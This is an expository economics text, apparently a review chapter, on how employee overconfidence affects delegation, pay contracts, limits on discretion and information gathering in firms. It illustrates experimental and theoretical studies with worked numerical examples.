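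The participants then played 30 rounds. In each, the computer paired an employer with an employee, and the employer offered one wage for a high output and another for a low one. The employee could refuse and receive 100 points, leaving the employer with nothing. If he accepted, he could spend 20 points to raise the chance of a high output by 30 percentage points. The chance also depended on his ability. Employers knew the scores and guesses of all the employees in their group but not which employee they were facing.

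In half of the rounds, ability was the employee's quiz score, so his opinion of himself mattered. In the other half, the computer assigned ability, keeping the group's abilities the same, and everyone knew how ability was distributed. By comparing the two halves, Sautmann could separate the effect of mistaken self-belief from other differences between the groups, such as the underconfident employees' better scores. The table shows her estimates for the early rounds of each half, in points per round.

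| | Employer's expected profit | Employee's expected payoff | Expected wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change for underconfident employees when the quiz score counts | −16.1 | +11.5 | +9.4 |
| Change for overconfident employees when the quiz score counts | +7.5 | −7.8 | −11.2 |
| Difference between the groups | 23.7 | −19.3 | −20.6 |

The difference in employers' profits is 36% of their average profit when the computer assigned ability, and the difference in wages is 16% of the average wage. Underconfidence lowered employers' profits more than overconfidence raised them, probably because the underconfident employees' guesses were further off. The fall in profits from underconfident employees is not statistically significant across all offers, but it is significant, at 13.5 points, among accepted offers.

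Over all the rounds, the difference in employers' profits falls to 8.9 points and is no longer distinguishable from zero. Sautmann attributes this to learning. Employees saw three outcomes in each round they worked, and the wages they would accept moved towards what their real abilities justified. Workers outside the laboratory may learn more slowly, as the truck drivers did, in which case the effect on wages should last longer.

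The employers adjusted wages but hardly changed incentives. Sautmann calculated that in one session, an employer facing the underconfident group should have paid 44 points for a low output and only 2 for a high one. This is profitable because an underconfident employee values pay for failure, which he expects to receive more often than he actually will. Only 6 of the 46 employers ever offered more for a low output than for a high one. The others may have thought such offers unfair or expected employees to refuse them, although the few employees who received them were not more likely to refuse.

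The experiment may exaggerate the cost of hiring underconfident people, because an employee who refused an offer always got 100 points, however able he thought he was. Outside the laboratory, someone who underrates his ability may expect to do badly in other jobs too, and so accept lower pay. He costs more to hire only if he underrates himself more in this job than elsewhere, or if his other options pay a fixed wage.

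### Who is underconfident?

Sautmann found that women guessed their quiz scores 0.41 points lower than men with the same score did. Asian and Black participants also rated themselves lower than white participants with the same score. She concludes that employers in the experiment would prefer to hire men over equally able women simply because men are more overconfident. An employer who could not observe confidence might use gender as a clue to it, and so treat men and women differently without disliking either.

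The effect would be small in this setting. The two groups of employees differed by 3.7 points in how far they misjudged their scores and by about 20 points in wages. If wages move in proportion, a gap of 0.41 would change them by a little over 2 points, or less than 2%. Sautmann also warns that the gap may not carry over to other kinds of task. Her argument does not explain why women earn less than men, because in her model an underconfident woman is less attractive to hire but, if hired, gets a better deal than an overconfident man.

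Underconfident people may also lose by trying too few new things. Tyack, Arouna and colleagues (2026), in *Underconfidence and the low-experimentation trap*, measured how willing 1,957 West African farmers were to experiment with drought-resistant crop varieties. Underconfident farmers, who were disproportionately women, were less willing than unbiased ones. Overconfident farmers did not differ from unbiased ones in their willingness. These farmers were deciding for themselves, so the study does not measure what an employer would lose. But a firm that needs its employees to try new methods could face the same problem, and paying them a fixed salary would not solve it.

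## What can pay and limits on discretion do that confidence cannot?

Confidence can even out an employee's errors but cannot reduce their average. Even with the best level of overconfidence, a manager who wants to pay 2 after a poor year and 10 after a strong one overpays by 1 every time. The CEO can reduce the remaining loss by paying him for particular decisions or by limiting which decisions he may make.

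### Paying for the right action

Espitia adds pay to the model by letting the firm promise money for particular actions. Payments cannot be negative, so the firm cannot fine the employee. If w(x) is the payment for action x, the employee's payoff is −(x − y(θ))² + w(x) and the firm's is −(x − θ)² − w(x). Pay is in the same units as the losses, so paying the manager 1 lowers the CEO's payoff as much as a bonus that is €1,000 too high.

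With two signals, the firm needs to reward only two actions, one for each signal. Any other action earns nothing. Suppose the manager would set a bonus of 3 and the CEO wants 2. If he lowers the bonus by d, his own expected loss rises by d², so she has to pay him d². Her loss from the error falls from 1 to (1 − d)², and her total cost is

(1 − d)² + d².

Her cost is lowest when d is one half. She then pays the manager 0.25 to set a bonus of 2.5, and her cost falls from 1 to 0.5. She stops halfway because each further step costs more than the one before and gains her less. The same calculation works for any distance between them, so pay always halves the loss from the manager's bias.

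| Manager | Impression | Bonus he prefers | Bonus the CEO wants | Bonus she rewards | His extra pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-calibrated | Unfavourable | 3.6 | 2 | 2.8 | 0.64 |
| Well-calibrated | Favourable | 8.4 | 8 | 8.2 | 0.04 |
| Best overconfident | Unfavourable | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Best overconfident | Favourable | 9 | 8 | 8.5 | 0.25 |

With pay, the CEO's expected loss falls from 17.36 to 16.68 if the manager is well-calibrated, and from 17 to 16.5 if he has the ideal level of overconfidence. Her gain from overconfidence therefore halves, from 0.36 to 0.18.

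Proposition 4 in Espitia's paper generalises the example. If the average bias is not too large, the firm wants the same beliefs with pay as without it, and it pays the same amount for both actions:

w₁ = w₂ = ¼ E[c]².

Pay does not change which beliefs are best, because it halves the loss from bias whatever the employee believes, so the same beliefs still minimise it. The ideal employee's pay is flat because he errs by the same amount after every signal, so correcting him always costs the same. A well-calibrated manager must be paid much more for giving a low bonus than a high one, because he finds low bonuses much harder to give.

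The overconfident manager's "flat" pay still depends on the bonus he sets. He earns 0.25 for a bonus of 2.5 or 8.5 and nothing for a bonus of 3, and without that difference he would go back to 3. The payment only just makes up for setting a bonus he thinks is too low, so he is no better off.

Pay can do more when the manager cares more about money relative to the decision. Espitia assumes that the manager and the CEO trade off the two at the same rate. If the manager minded a wrong bonus only a quarter as much, the CEO could move him four-fifths of the way to her preferred bonus for a small sum. Pay would then remove 80% of the loss from his bias, and overconfidence would be worth only 0.07 to her.

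### When flat pay stops working

The proposition requires the average bias to be no larger than the gap between the two actions the firm wants. In the bonus example that gap is 6. If a manager always wanted to pay 8 too much, he would want to pay 10 after an unfavourable impression and 16 after a favourable one. The CEO would reward bonuses of 6 and 12 equally. After an unfavourable impression, the manager would set 12, because it is closer than 6 to the 10 he wants, and he would still collect the payment.

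But she would not delegate to him. With pay, her expected loss with the ideal employee is 16 plus half the squared average bias, compared with 25 if she decides alone, so she should delegate only if the average bias is below about 4.2. With any two signals, firms should start deciding for themselves before they reach the limit in the proposition.

Without pay the limit was 3, so pay makes delegation worthwhile more often. For example, the CEO did slightly better deciding without the manager who wanted to pay 5.8 and 10, even if he was certain of his impressions. If she can pay him, her loss from working with him falls from 25.22 to 20.61, and she should let him decide.

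The formula for flat pay also assumes that the firm can find someone with the ideal level of confidence. The manager who dislikes differences in pay, and who wants to pay 3 and 7, would have to be more than certain, which is impossible. His average bias is zero, so the formula implies that the CEO should pay him nothing. But even when he is certain, he sets 3 where she wants 2 and 7 where she wants 8. She should pay him 0.25 to set 2.5 or 7.5 instead, which lowers her loss from 17 to 16.5. Here pay makes him react more, a role that Espitia's result gives to confidence.

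A more serious problem arises when the employee can receive many different signals. Flat pay works only if the actions the firm rewards are at least as far apart as the average bias. If the CEO paid 0.25 for every bonus between 2.5 and 8.5, a manager who wanted to pay a bonus of 4 would do so and collect the 0.25, so the payment would not change his choice. Espitia's appendix extends the flat-pay result to a state that can take any value in a range, but the proof doesn't rule out this response. The result therefore seems to fail in that case, at least when the employee's preferred action changes smoothly with his signal.

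Krishna and Morgan (2008), in *Contracting for information under imperfect commitment*, studied how to pay an informed employee who wants something different from the firm, and found that pay helps most when the difference is moderate. They also solved the case in which the firm can commit fully to a scheme and the employee always wants a fixed amount more than it does. Suppose a manager knows exactly what bonus each subordinate deserves, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and always wants to give 2 more. Under the best scheme, the firm pays him 3 for giving a subordinate who deserves nothing a bonus of 1 instead of 2. His extra pay shrinks as the bonus rises, and reaches zero for a subordinate who deserves 2. For subordinates who deserve more than that, he gives whatever bonus he likes, up to a cap of 8.

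The CEO pays the manager for restraint only at the bottom of the scale, because paying for it higher up would mean paying him more for smaller bonuses too. To get him to lower the bonus of someone who deserves 4, she would also have to raise his pay for every bonus below that, or he would give the higher bonus to people who deserve less and take the money. Even the best scheme only reduces her expected loss from 2.93, with the cap alone, to 2.80.

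### Limiting what the employee may choose

Most of that gain comes from the cap, and a firm can set a cap without paying anyone. *Generalized Delegation* (Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, interval delegation, in which the employee may take any action between a floor and a cap. A firm can also offer a short list of options. For example, a hospital might ask its volunteers to choose among fixed shifts.

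In the bonus example, the CEO can solve the problem by allowing only bonuses of 2 and 8. After an unfavourable impression, the well-calibrated manager would like to pay 3.6, so he chooses 2, which is closer than 8. After a favourable one, he would like to pay 8.4, so he chooses 8. The CEO's expected loss is 16, as low as if she had his impression and decided herself. She needs neither pay incentives for the manager nor an overconfident manager, which seriously weakens the example as an argument for overconfidence. Espitia leaves out such limits on discretion.

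The list works so well because there are only two impressions. In the earlier example with three, the CEO wanted to pay 3, 5 and 7, and the well-calibrated manager would have paid 4.4, 6 and 7.6. If she allowed only 3, 5 and 7, he would pay 5 rather than 3 after an unfavourable impression, because 5 is closer to 4.4.

When a manager's impressions of performance vary continuously, limiting him to a list of bonuses or banning a gap in the range can easily do harm. Suppose the CEO forbids bonuses between 4 and 6 to make a hesitant manager more decisive. The manager then has to pay 4 or 6 to average performers who should get 5. If the bonuses she wants are evenly spread over a range, a gap helps her only if he wants to move less than half as far from the middle as she does. If he wants to move 80% as far and has no average bias, more confidence can correct him but limits can't. A gap makes her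 worse off, and so does a floor or a cap, since he already stays too close to the middle.

Gaps have another use when the employee always wants to invest more than the firm does. In the model by He and colleagues, the head office's best policy is to set a default investment and also allow a range of much larger ones. When market conditions are poor, the local manager would like to invest slightly more than the default, but the smallest permitted increase is so large that he prefers the default. He uses the higher range only when the market is good enough to justify it.

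Alonso and Matouschek found that an interval of permitted decisions is best when the firm's and the employee's preferences are similar enough, and also in one case where they want exactly the same thing.

### When overconfidence is the only disagreement

Scott Ashworth and Sasso analysed this case in *Delegation to an Overconfident Expert* (2019), which was first a chapter of Sasso's *Three Essays on Delegation* (2017). They wanted to explain why politicians who rely on experts so rarely use money to influence them, when earlier models implied that payments would help. In those models the expert wants a different policy from the policymaker. Ashworth and Sasso instead assume that the two have the same goals but disagree about how accurate the expert's information is. One of their examples is a set of climate experts whose ranges for future temperatures did not overlap, so some of the ranges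 must have been wrong.

The state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The expert's signal is either true or noise, as in the continuous version of Espitia's model. The policymaker thinks it is true with probability π_L, and the expert thinks this probability is π_E, which is higher. After a signal s, their ideal policies are

policymaker: π_L s + (1 − π_L)/2,

expert: π_E s + (1 − π_E)/2.

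The difference between their choices is (π_E − π_L)(s − ½). It is zero when the signal s is ½, because both would then choose ½ however much they trusted it. If they trust the signal to different degrees, they disagree more the further it is from ½.

To compare this case with the earlier examples, we can use a scale from 0 to 10. Suppose a CEO thinks a manager's signal is true 60% of the time and the manager thinks 80%. Both want to pay subordinates exactly what they deserve.

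| Signal | Bonus the CEO wants | Bonus the manager wants | Bonus under the best floor and cap | Pay needed to make him do exactly what she wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2.6 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 7.5 | 6.5 | 7 | 7 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 8 | 9 | 7.4 | 0 |

The last column shows why the CEO should not use pay. To keep the manager away from extreme bonuses, she has to pay him more the closer the bonus is to the middle of the scale. She would pay him most for a bonus of 5, which he would have chosen anyway. The scheme would cost her 2 on average and save her only 0.33, her expected loss from letting him decide freely.

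A milder scheme doesn't help either. Ashworth and Sasso prove that the best arrangement uses only a floor and a cap, with no payments. To save money, the CEO would want the manager to spend less time near the middle, where he costs the most to pay. They calculate that over any stretch around the middle where she paid him, the bonus would have to rise by π_E + π_L/2 for each unit of the signal. In the example that is 1.1, while she wants 0.6 and he would choose 0.8 without pay, so the payments would make his overreaction worse.

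In the example, the best floor is 2.6 and the best cap is 7.4. The manager would go below the floor only when his signal is under 2. For signals between 0 and 2, the CEO wants to pay between 2 and 3.2, and the average of these is 2.6. The cap follows in the same way from signals above 8. In general, the floor starts to bind when the signal is below

(π_E − π_L) / (2π_E − π_L),

so the permitted range narrows as the disagreement grows. Here it reduces the CEO's expected loss from his overreaction from 0.33 to 0.12.

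A firm needs only a cap on an employee who always wants a little more than it does, but it needs both an upper and a lower limit on an overconfident one. Baker and Kornhauser found the same difference when a CEO can overrule decisions but cannot commit to rules in advance. She never reverses a no from a zealot, because he is inclined to say yes, but she may reverse either a yes or a no from an overconfident CIO.

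The CEO in the table judges by her own beliefs, and Ashworth and Sasso need only assume that she thinks the manager is overconfident. If he is right about his signal, she and the manager both lose 0.34 from her floor and cap, more than the 0.21 she expected to gain. Espitia avoids the question of who is right by assuming that the firm knows how accurate the signal is.

### Hiring someone too confident and limiting him

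In Espitia's model, overconfidence corrects a conflict of interest, while in Ashworth and Sasso's it is the only source of conflict, so the policymaker only wants to limit its effects.

A firm may have an employee who is reluctant to react to his information but trusts it even more than the firm would like. Suppose a manager wants to move 80% as far as the CEO, has no average bias, and gets a signal that is true 60% of the time. The CEO wants the bonus to rise by 0.6 for each unit of the signal, so the best manager of this type thinks the signal is true 75% of the time. One who is certain of it raises the bonus by 0.8 per unit. He therefore behaves exactly like the manager in the table, and the same floor and cap suit him.

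Without limits, the CEO would do better with a well-calibrated manager than with anyone who thinks the signal is true more than 90% of the time. With the best floor and cap, her expected loss from bias is 0.12 whether the manager is well calibrated or completely certain. If she can set these limits, she doesn't have to measure candidates' confidence nearly as precisely, because she can correct for too much confidence, though not for too much caution.

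## Does an overconfident employee gather more information?

In Espitia's model the employee's signal is free, so his confidence affects only how he uses it. In most jobs, gathering information takes time and effort. If only the employee spends that time and effort, the firm wants more research than he does, even if they agree about everything else. Overconfidence can make him do more research, because he overrates what an hour of it will tell him, or less, because he soon thinks he knows enough.

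### Research that takes time

*Imposing Commitment to Rein in Overconfidence in Learning* (Fernandez, Mayskaya and Nikandrova, 2024) studies an employee who has to choose between two answers that are equally likely to be right, such as a manager deciding which of two suppliers is more reliable. A correct choice is worth 1 to him and 1 to the firm, and a wrong one is worth nothing to either. Each unit of time he spends on research lowers his payoff by c and doesn't affect the firm's.

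His evidence works like a running total. On average it rises by 1 per unit of time if the first supplier is better and falls by 1 if the second is, but it also moves at random. After research of length T, the total points to the right supplier with probability

Φ(√T),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. A quarter of a unit makes him right 69% of the time, one unit 84% and four units 98%.

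Fernandez and colleagues measure overconfidence by η (eta), the precision the employee thinks his information has divided by its actual precision, where precision is the inverse of the variance of the random movements. If η is 2, he believes that variance is half its true size, so one hour of research seems as informative to him as two hours really are. He then expects to be right with probability Φ(√(2T)).

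This confidence matters only because it affects how long he looks. Both suppliers start out equally likely to be better, so for any given evidence he picks whichever one the total favours, however much he trusts the evidence.

### When he has to fix the duration in advance

If the manager must decide at the start how long to research, overconfidence has two opposing effects. He thinks each hour yields more evidence than it does, so evidence seems to take less effort to gather, and this encourages him to research longer. Fernandez and colleagues call this the cost effect. But he also expects the hours he has already planned to tell him a lot, so a further hour seems less useful. They call this oversaturation.

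A little algebra shows which effect is stronger. Let x = √(ηT), so that Φ(x) is how often he expects to be right. He adds research until the last bit of time is worth exactly what it costs, which gives

T = x × φ(x) / (2c),

where φ is the height of the bell curve. Greater confidence always raises x, but x × φ(x) rises only until x is 1 and then falls. At x = 1 he expects to be right 84% of the time. Extra confidence therefore lengthens the research of someone who expects to be right less often than that, and shortens the research of someone who expects to be right more often.

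If research costs 0.1 per unit of time, a well-calibrated manager spends 1.20 units on it and is right 86% of the time. He is already past the point where more confidence would lead him to do more research. A manager who thinks his information is twice as precise as it is spends only 1.02 units. He expects to be right 92% of the time but is right 84% of the time.

If research costs 0.3, the well-calibrated manager spends 0.32 units and is right 71% of the time. The manager who thinks his information is twice as precise as it is spends 0.40 units and is right 74% of the time, although he expects 81%. The firm now gains from his mistake because he would otherwise have done so little research.

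The best level of overconfidence for the firm is 2c√(2eπ), or about 8.3 times the cost c. At a cost of 0.3, the best manager rates his information about 2.5 times as precise as it is. At 0.1, the formula gives 0.83, so the firm would prefer a slightly underconfident manager.

### When he can stop whenever he likes

In most jobs, people stop researching when they feel sure enough. Being able to choose when to stop benefits both a well-calibrated manager and the firm. At a cost of 0.1, he stops when he is 94% sure, which takes 1.17 units of time on average, and he is right 94% of the time. He would spend about as long if the duration were fixed, but he uses the time better when he can stop early in clear cases and continue in doubtful ones.

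A manager who thinks his information is twice as precise as it is does badly when he is free to decide how long to research. He overestimates how much he learns from each unit of research, so he holds out until he feels 97% sure. A well-calibrated manager would need 1.65 units on average to reach that level of certainty. The overconfident manager expects to need half as much, 0.82 units, but he stops after an average of 0.62 and is right only 85% of the time.

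The fall from 0.82 to 0.62 comes from what Fernandez and colleagues call oversensitivity. The manager expects his running total to move fairly steadily toward the better supplier, so he mistakes large random jumps for evidence. Because the total is noisier than he believes, it reaches the level that convinces him sooner than he expected, and quite often in favor of the worse supplier.

When the employee can stop gathering information whenever he likes, the combined harm from oversaturation and oversensitivity always exceeds the benefit of the cost effect. Any increase in confidence therefore makes his decisions worse for the firm, and an underconfident employee decides better than a well-calibrated one. A manager who thinks his information is only half as precise as it is keeps checking for longer. He is right 98% of the time when the cost of checking is 0.1, compared with 94% for a well-calibrated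 manager, and 83% of the time when the cost is 0.3, compared with 80%.

### Fixing the duration and choosing the employee

Fixing the duration in advance removes oversensitivity, because the manager has to collect all the evidence even if a run of luck convinces him early. He then picks the supplier that a well-calibrated person would pick with the same evidence. But the firm loses the benefit of letting him stop early in clear cases and go on in doubtful ones, so it should fix the duration only if he is overconfident enough. At a research cost of 0.1, by the paper's formulas, he has to overrate the precision of his information by a factor of more than about 2.15. This threshold rises with the cost, because flexibility is worth more when research is expensive, but it never exceeds about 2.47.

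The table shows how often each manager is right. The last column gives the best level of confidence for a fixed duration.

| Cost per unit of time | Well-calibrated, stops freely | Well-calibrated, fixed duration | Doubles the precision, stops freely | Doubles the precision, fixed duration | Best confidence, fixed duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93.6% | 86.3% | 85.2% | 84.4% | 86.4% (η = 0.83) |
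| 0.3 | 80.4% | 71.4% | 75.0% | 73.6% | 73.7% (η = 2.5) |
| 1 | 62.0% | 57.8% | 61.4% | 60.4% | 63.6% (η = 8.3) |

At a cost of 0.3, the overconfident manager is right 74% of the time, which is better than a well-calibrated manager does only if the well-calibrated manager must also fix the duration in advance. A well-calibrated manager who can stop when he likes is right 80% of the time. A manager who only doubles the precision never does better than that well-calibrated manager, whatever the cost.

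Fernandez and colleagues prove that when research is costly enough, the firm does best to hire a suitably overconfident employee and fix how long he researches. When research costs less, the firm should hire a well-calibrated employee and let him decide when to stop. The switch happens when a unit of research costs about 0.75. A full unit raises the chance of a correct choice from 50% to 84%, which is worth 0.34 to the employee, so research at that point costs more than twice what it is worth to him. Either employee then chooses correctly only about 66% of the time.

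The firm also needs a lot of overconfidence at that point. Its ideal employee believes his information is about six times as precise as it is, so his typical error is 2.5 times as large as he thinks. Mistakes of this size do occur, as the finance chiefs in the Duke surveys understated the variability of the stock market by a factor of about three. But an executive who underrates how much the market varies may not overrate his own research in the same way. The employee's overconfidence does not have to be exactly ideal, because at a cost of 1 the firm gains from anyone who overrates the precision of his information by a factor of about 3 to 25.

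### Can a firm hold him to it?

A firm that can enforce a duration could also choose it, and Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that it would then pick the longest one the employee would accept. At a cost of 0.3, a well-calibrated manager who would otherwise get nothing would accept 3.2 units and be right 96% of the time, so the firm would have little use for overconfidence. Their result applies to a firm that can make the employee commit to a duration but cannot choose it for him.

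This arrangement is more plausible if the employee commits the resources for the research up front, for example by recruiting all the subjects for an experiment, buying a year's subscription to a data service or turning down other projects. He then gives up nothing more by continuing, so he has no reason to stop, even if nobody is watching. But he would rather be free to stop, so the firm must also refuse to renegotiate. If he could reopen the agreement at any time, he would behave as if he had never committed himself.

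Fernandez and colleagues suggest that their model could explain why some courts set timetables before a hearing starts. Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal, for example, fixes a target date for the main hearing. A timetable prevents judges from adjusting to what they hear, which makes sense if they are likely to make up their minds too early. But it also limits delay and expense, so courts might adopt one even if their judges were perfectly calibrated.

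The manager could also discover his mistake from how much his evidence varies. In the model, a short period of observation would reveal the true amount of noise, but the model assumes that he ignores this evidence, on the grounds that overconfident people resist it. The executives and drivers who stayed overconfident for years give this some support. The hiring result holds even if he does learn, because under free stopping he would then behave like a well-calibrated employee, and the firm never wanted an overconfident employee who could stop freely.

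The assumption that both answers start out equally likely matters more. If one supplier is the favourite, a little research may persuade an overconfident manager to choose the other when the firm would still want the favourite. When research is expensive and he stops quickly, the firm may prefer not to hire him. But mild overconfidence causes less oversensitivity in this case, so a mildly overconfident employee can be better than a well-calibrated one even if he is free to stop.

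### When research is all or nothing

Oversaturation and oversensitivity both depend on the employee being able to do a little less research. In Gervais, Heaton and Odean's *Overconfidence, Compensation Contracts, and Capital Budgeting*, the manager either makes the effort to investigate a project and receives a signal about it, or learns nothing.

For example, suppose a manager can commission a single study to compare the two suppliers. The study is right 80% of the time and takes effort he values at 0.35, where a correct choice is worth 1 to him. A well-calibrated manager expects the study to raise his chance of being right from 50% to 80%, a gain of 0.30, so he doesn't commission it. A manager who thinks the study is right 90% of the time expects a gain of 0.40 and commissions it, which raises the firm's chance of a correct choice from 50% to 80%. A still more confident manager would do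 the same. Only the cost effect is at work here, so more confidence never leads to less research.

In Gervais and colleagues' model, the firm also ties the manager's pay to results, and it has to design that pay so that he both investigates and acts on what he finds. For some projects, no pay scheme achieves this with a well-calibrated manager and still leaves the firm a profit. A profitable scheme can exist if the manager is overconfident but otherwise identical, even if neither manager minds risk.

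Gervais and colleagues predict that overconfident managers will be more common in jobs that demand great effort and are hard to monitor, such as running young firms backed by venture capital or firms that do a lot of research and development. The model of gradual research gives a reason to doubt this. If nobody can see how hard a manager is working, he can usually stop when he likes, and then his overconfidence makes his research worse. The prediction is more plausible for jobs where the effort comes in one large piece or has to be made at the start.

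It also matters what the employee is overconfident about. In both models he overestimates how much he will learn. Downs (2020), in *Essays on Optimal Contracts with Overconfidence*, instead studies an employee who overestimates the chance of good news. A firm hires him to find out what a project would cost him and to carry it out if the cost is low.

In an invented example, a project costs the employee 10 if it is easy and 30 if it is difficult, and half of all projects are easy. The firm values the project at 20 and pays him 15 for completing it. He can pay 2 to find out whether it is easy. A well-calibrated employee checks first, because going ahead without checking would lose him 5 on average. An employee who thinks 90% of projects are easy expects to earn 3 by going ahead without checking and only 2.5 by checking, so he doesn't check.

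The firm has to offer an overconfident employee stronger incentives to investigate. His optimism also makes him willing to accept lower pay, and Downs finds that these two effects can make the firm's profit rise, then fall and then rise again as he becomes more overconfident. If he is extremely overconfident, no contract will make him investigate.

### Employees who research more because they see things differently

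A firm can also get more research from an employee whose confidence in his information is accurate, if his opinions or preferences differ from the firm's.

One example is the minister in the model by Ilinov and colleagues, who does best for the president if he favours the same policy as she does but is less sure of it. A minister who thinks the odds are even learns the most, but he doesn't give her favourite the advantage she thinks it deserves. If she gives it a probability of μ, the best minister gives it

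√μ / (√μ + √(1 − μ)).

A president who is 80% sure that one of two policies is better should therefore appoint a minister who is two-thirds sure of it. Suppose research is expensive enough that a minister who thinks the odds are even would do just enough to be right 80% of the time. A minister who is as sure as the president would do no research and always choose her favourite, so she would also expect him to be right 80% of the time. The minister who is two-thirds sure would be right 93% of the time when her favourite is better and 53% of the time when it isn't, so she would expect him to be right 85% of the time overall.

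A person could research both because he doubts the answer, like the minister, and because he trusts his methods, like the overconfident manager. Ilinov and colleagues also find that choosing the right minister works as well as paying him for particular decisions, and costs the president nothing.

Ball and Gao study an employee who wants a somewhat higher decision than the firm does. Effort raises his chance of discovering the state, but if he fails he learns nothing. The firm can encourage effort by banning the decision he would make if he learned nothing, which makes failure worse for him. If the employee shares the firm's wishes, the ban hurts the firm too, because it would want him to make that same decision when he learns nothing.

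A small difference between the decisions the employee and the firm want reduces this problem. Suppose decisions run from 0 to 10 and the firm would choose 5 if it knew nothing. To motivate an employee who wants the same decisions as the firm, it bans everything between 4 and 6. If his research fails, he chooses 4, and the firm's expected loss is 1 higher than if he had chosen 5. Now suppose he wants a decision 0.4 higher than the firm does in every state, and the firm raises every permitted decision by 0.4. His incentive to do research is unchanged. If his research fails, he is indifferent between 4.4 and 6.4, and Ball and Gao assume that he chooses 4.4, which the firm prefers. The extra loss falls from 1 to 0.36. If his research succeeds, his decisions are 0.4 higher than those of an employee who shares the firm's wishes, which raises the firm's expected loss by 0.16. The firm gains overall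 if his research fails more than one time in five.

The benefit is modest and exists only for certain research costs. In Ball and Gao's main example, put on the same scale, the best bias is never more than about 0.45, while the firm would still delegate to an informed employee with a bias just under 5. So a firm should not look for someone whose wishes differ greatly from its own.

In *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009), the employee advises and the boss decides. Suppose a CEO's best guess is that a budget should be 5, while her adviser's is 7. Both guesses have a variance of 25, and both people would move halfway towards any evidence he finds. They would choose the same budget if they knew the facts. Each person's loss is the squared error in the budget. Without evidence, she chooses 5, which he thinks is 2 too low on average, so he expects a loss of 25 + 4 = 29. With evidence,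 the variance falls to 12.5 and the gap between their guesses to 1, so he expects a loss of 12.5 + 1 = 13.5. Finding evidence therefore cuts his expected loss by 15.5. It would cut it by only 12.5 if he had agreed with her from the start, so the chance to persuade her adds 3.

An adviser who disagrees also has a reason to hide evidence against his opinion. The CEO knows this, so if the adviser says he found nothing, she suspects he is hiding something and moves the budget away from what he wants. This gives him another reason to find something he can show her. She doesn't see the evidence he hides, but Che and Kartik prove that when the disagreement is small, this hurts her less than his extra effort helps her. The CEO therefore does better with an adviser who disagrees with her a little than with one who fully agrees.

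An adviser whose preferences differ from the CEO's, but whose opinions don't, doesn't expect the evidence to persuade her. A small difference in preferences therefore may not help her, and in one numerical example a difference makes her worse off unless it is quite large.

Delegating the decision also removes the chance to persuade the CEO. The adviser who thinks the budget should be 7 can set it at 7, and finding the evidence is worth 12.5 to him, the same as to someone who agreed with her. Che and Kartik conclude that a boss who delegates should choose a like-minded person, and that she would do even better to keep the decision and choose an adviser who disagrees slightly. But in the model by Ilinov and colleagues, the best minister is the same whether he decides or only recommends. They suspect that Che and Kartik's adviser works harder only because he can choose how much to learn but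 not what to learn about. If he could choose both, he would probably look for different evidence instead of more of it.

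## What other gains might a firm get from an overconfident employee?

Besides changing how an employee gathers information or acts on it, confidence can make him cheaper to employ, more willing to take risks, or more believable when he announces a plan. These gains do not depend on how a conflict of interest varies with his information, so a firm might want an overconfident employee even in a job where Espitia's argument gives it no reason to.

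### Effort at a lower price

A firm that cannot see how hard someone works usually has to pay for results. *Overconfidence and Moral Hazard* (De la Rosa, 2007) studies this problem with a worker who dislikes risk and overestimates his chance of success, and a firm that doesn't mind risk. The firm knows that he overestimates his chance, he knows that the firm disagrees with him, and neither changes their mind.

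Suppose a company hires a sales director to win one large contract. He has a 60% chance of winning it if he works hard and a 40% chance if he doesn't. He values pay at the square root of its amount in thousands of euros, so €100,000 is worth 10 to him and €400,000 is worth only 20. Working hard subtracts 2 on the same scale, and he could earn a guaranteed €100,000 elsewhere without working hard.

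If the company could see his effort, it would pay him a fixed €144,000, which is worth 12 to him and is just enough to make the hard work worthwhile. Since it can't, it has to pay more for a win than for a loss. Hard work raises his chance of winning by 20 percentage points, so he will work hard only if the pay for a win is worth at least 10 more to him than the pay for a loss. The cheapest contract that achieves this and still attracts him pays €36,000 for a loss and €256,000 for a win. It costs the company €168,000 on average, which is €24,000 more than the fixed wage, and the extra compensates him for the risk.

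Now suppose he believes he would win 65% of the time with hard work, and still 40% without it. He needs a smaller bonus because he thinks effort adds 25 percentage points to his chance of winning. He is also easier to recruit, because he expects to collect the higher sum more often than he will. Santos-Pinto and de la Rosa call these the incentive effect and the participation effect. In the table, amounts are in thousands of euros, and the last column gives the safe salary elsewhere that would actually be as good for him as this job.

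| Chance of winning he believes in, with and without hard work | Pay for a loss | Pay for a win | Company's average cost | What the job is really worth to him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% (correct) | 36 | 256 | 168 | 100 |
| 65% and 40% | 46 | 219 | 150 | 92 |
| 80% and 40% | 26 | 188 | 123 | 69 |
| 65% and 50% | 11 | 278 | 171 | 87 |

The director who believes his chance of success is 80% would work hard for a much smaller difference in pay. He also cares little about his pay after a loss, since he hardly expects one. The company therefore bets against him by cutting that pay to €26,000, which De la Rosa calls the wager effect. As a result, he costs the company less than a director with accurate beliefs whose effort it could watch.

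The director in the last row also overestimates himself, but his mistake hurts both sides. He thinks he has an even chance of winning without much work, so he sees less point in working hard, and the company has to offer him a bigger bonus. A firm gains reliably only from a worker who overrates what his effort achieves. A worker who believes that his presence alone guarantees success can cost more than one who judges himself accurately. *Optimism, overconfidence, and moral hazard* (2023) also separates overconfidence from optimism and gives each a basis in how people behave.

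Overestimation can also make an employee work harder. Suppose a win is worth €300,000 more to the company than a loss. Hard work then earns the company €60,000 on average, but persuading the accurate director to do it costs €68,000 more than a fixed salary of €100,000, so the company would settle for less effort. Persuading the director in the second row costs only €50,000 more, so he works hard and the company profits.

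De la Rosa suggests that overconfidence could explain why small bonuses sometimes work surprisingly well. In 1995, Continental Airlines began paying its hourly employees $65 for each month in which it ranked among the industry's top five for punctuality, and punctuality improved notably. Employees who overrate their influence on punctuality might respond to such a bonus. But an earlier study credited the improvement to employees monitoring one another, and the results alone don't show which explanation is right.

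### Who gets the benefit

In the table, the company keeps the whole gain because the director's only alternative is a job at a fixed salary. If several companies want him and know his real chances, they bid up his pay until none of them expects a profit. Suppose his pay then averages €168,000, whatever he believes. An accurate director still gets €36,000 or €256,000. A director who believes his chance is 65% gets €57,000 or €242,000. The job is worth €107,000 to him instead of €100,000, because he needs a smaller bonus and so bears less risk.

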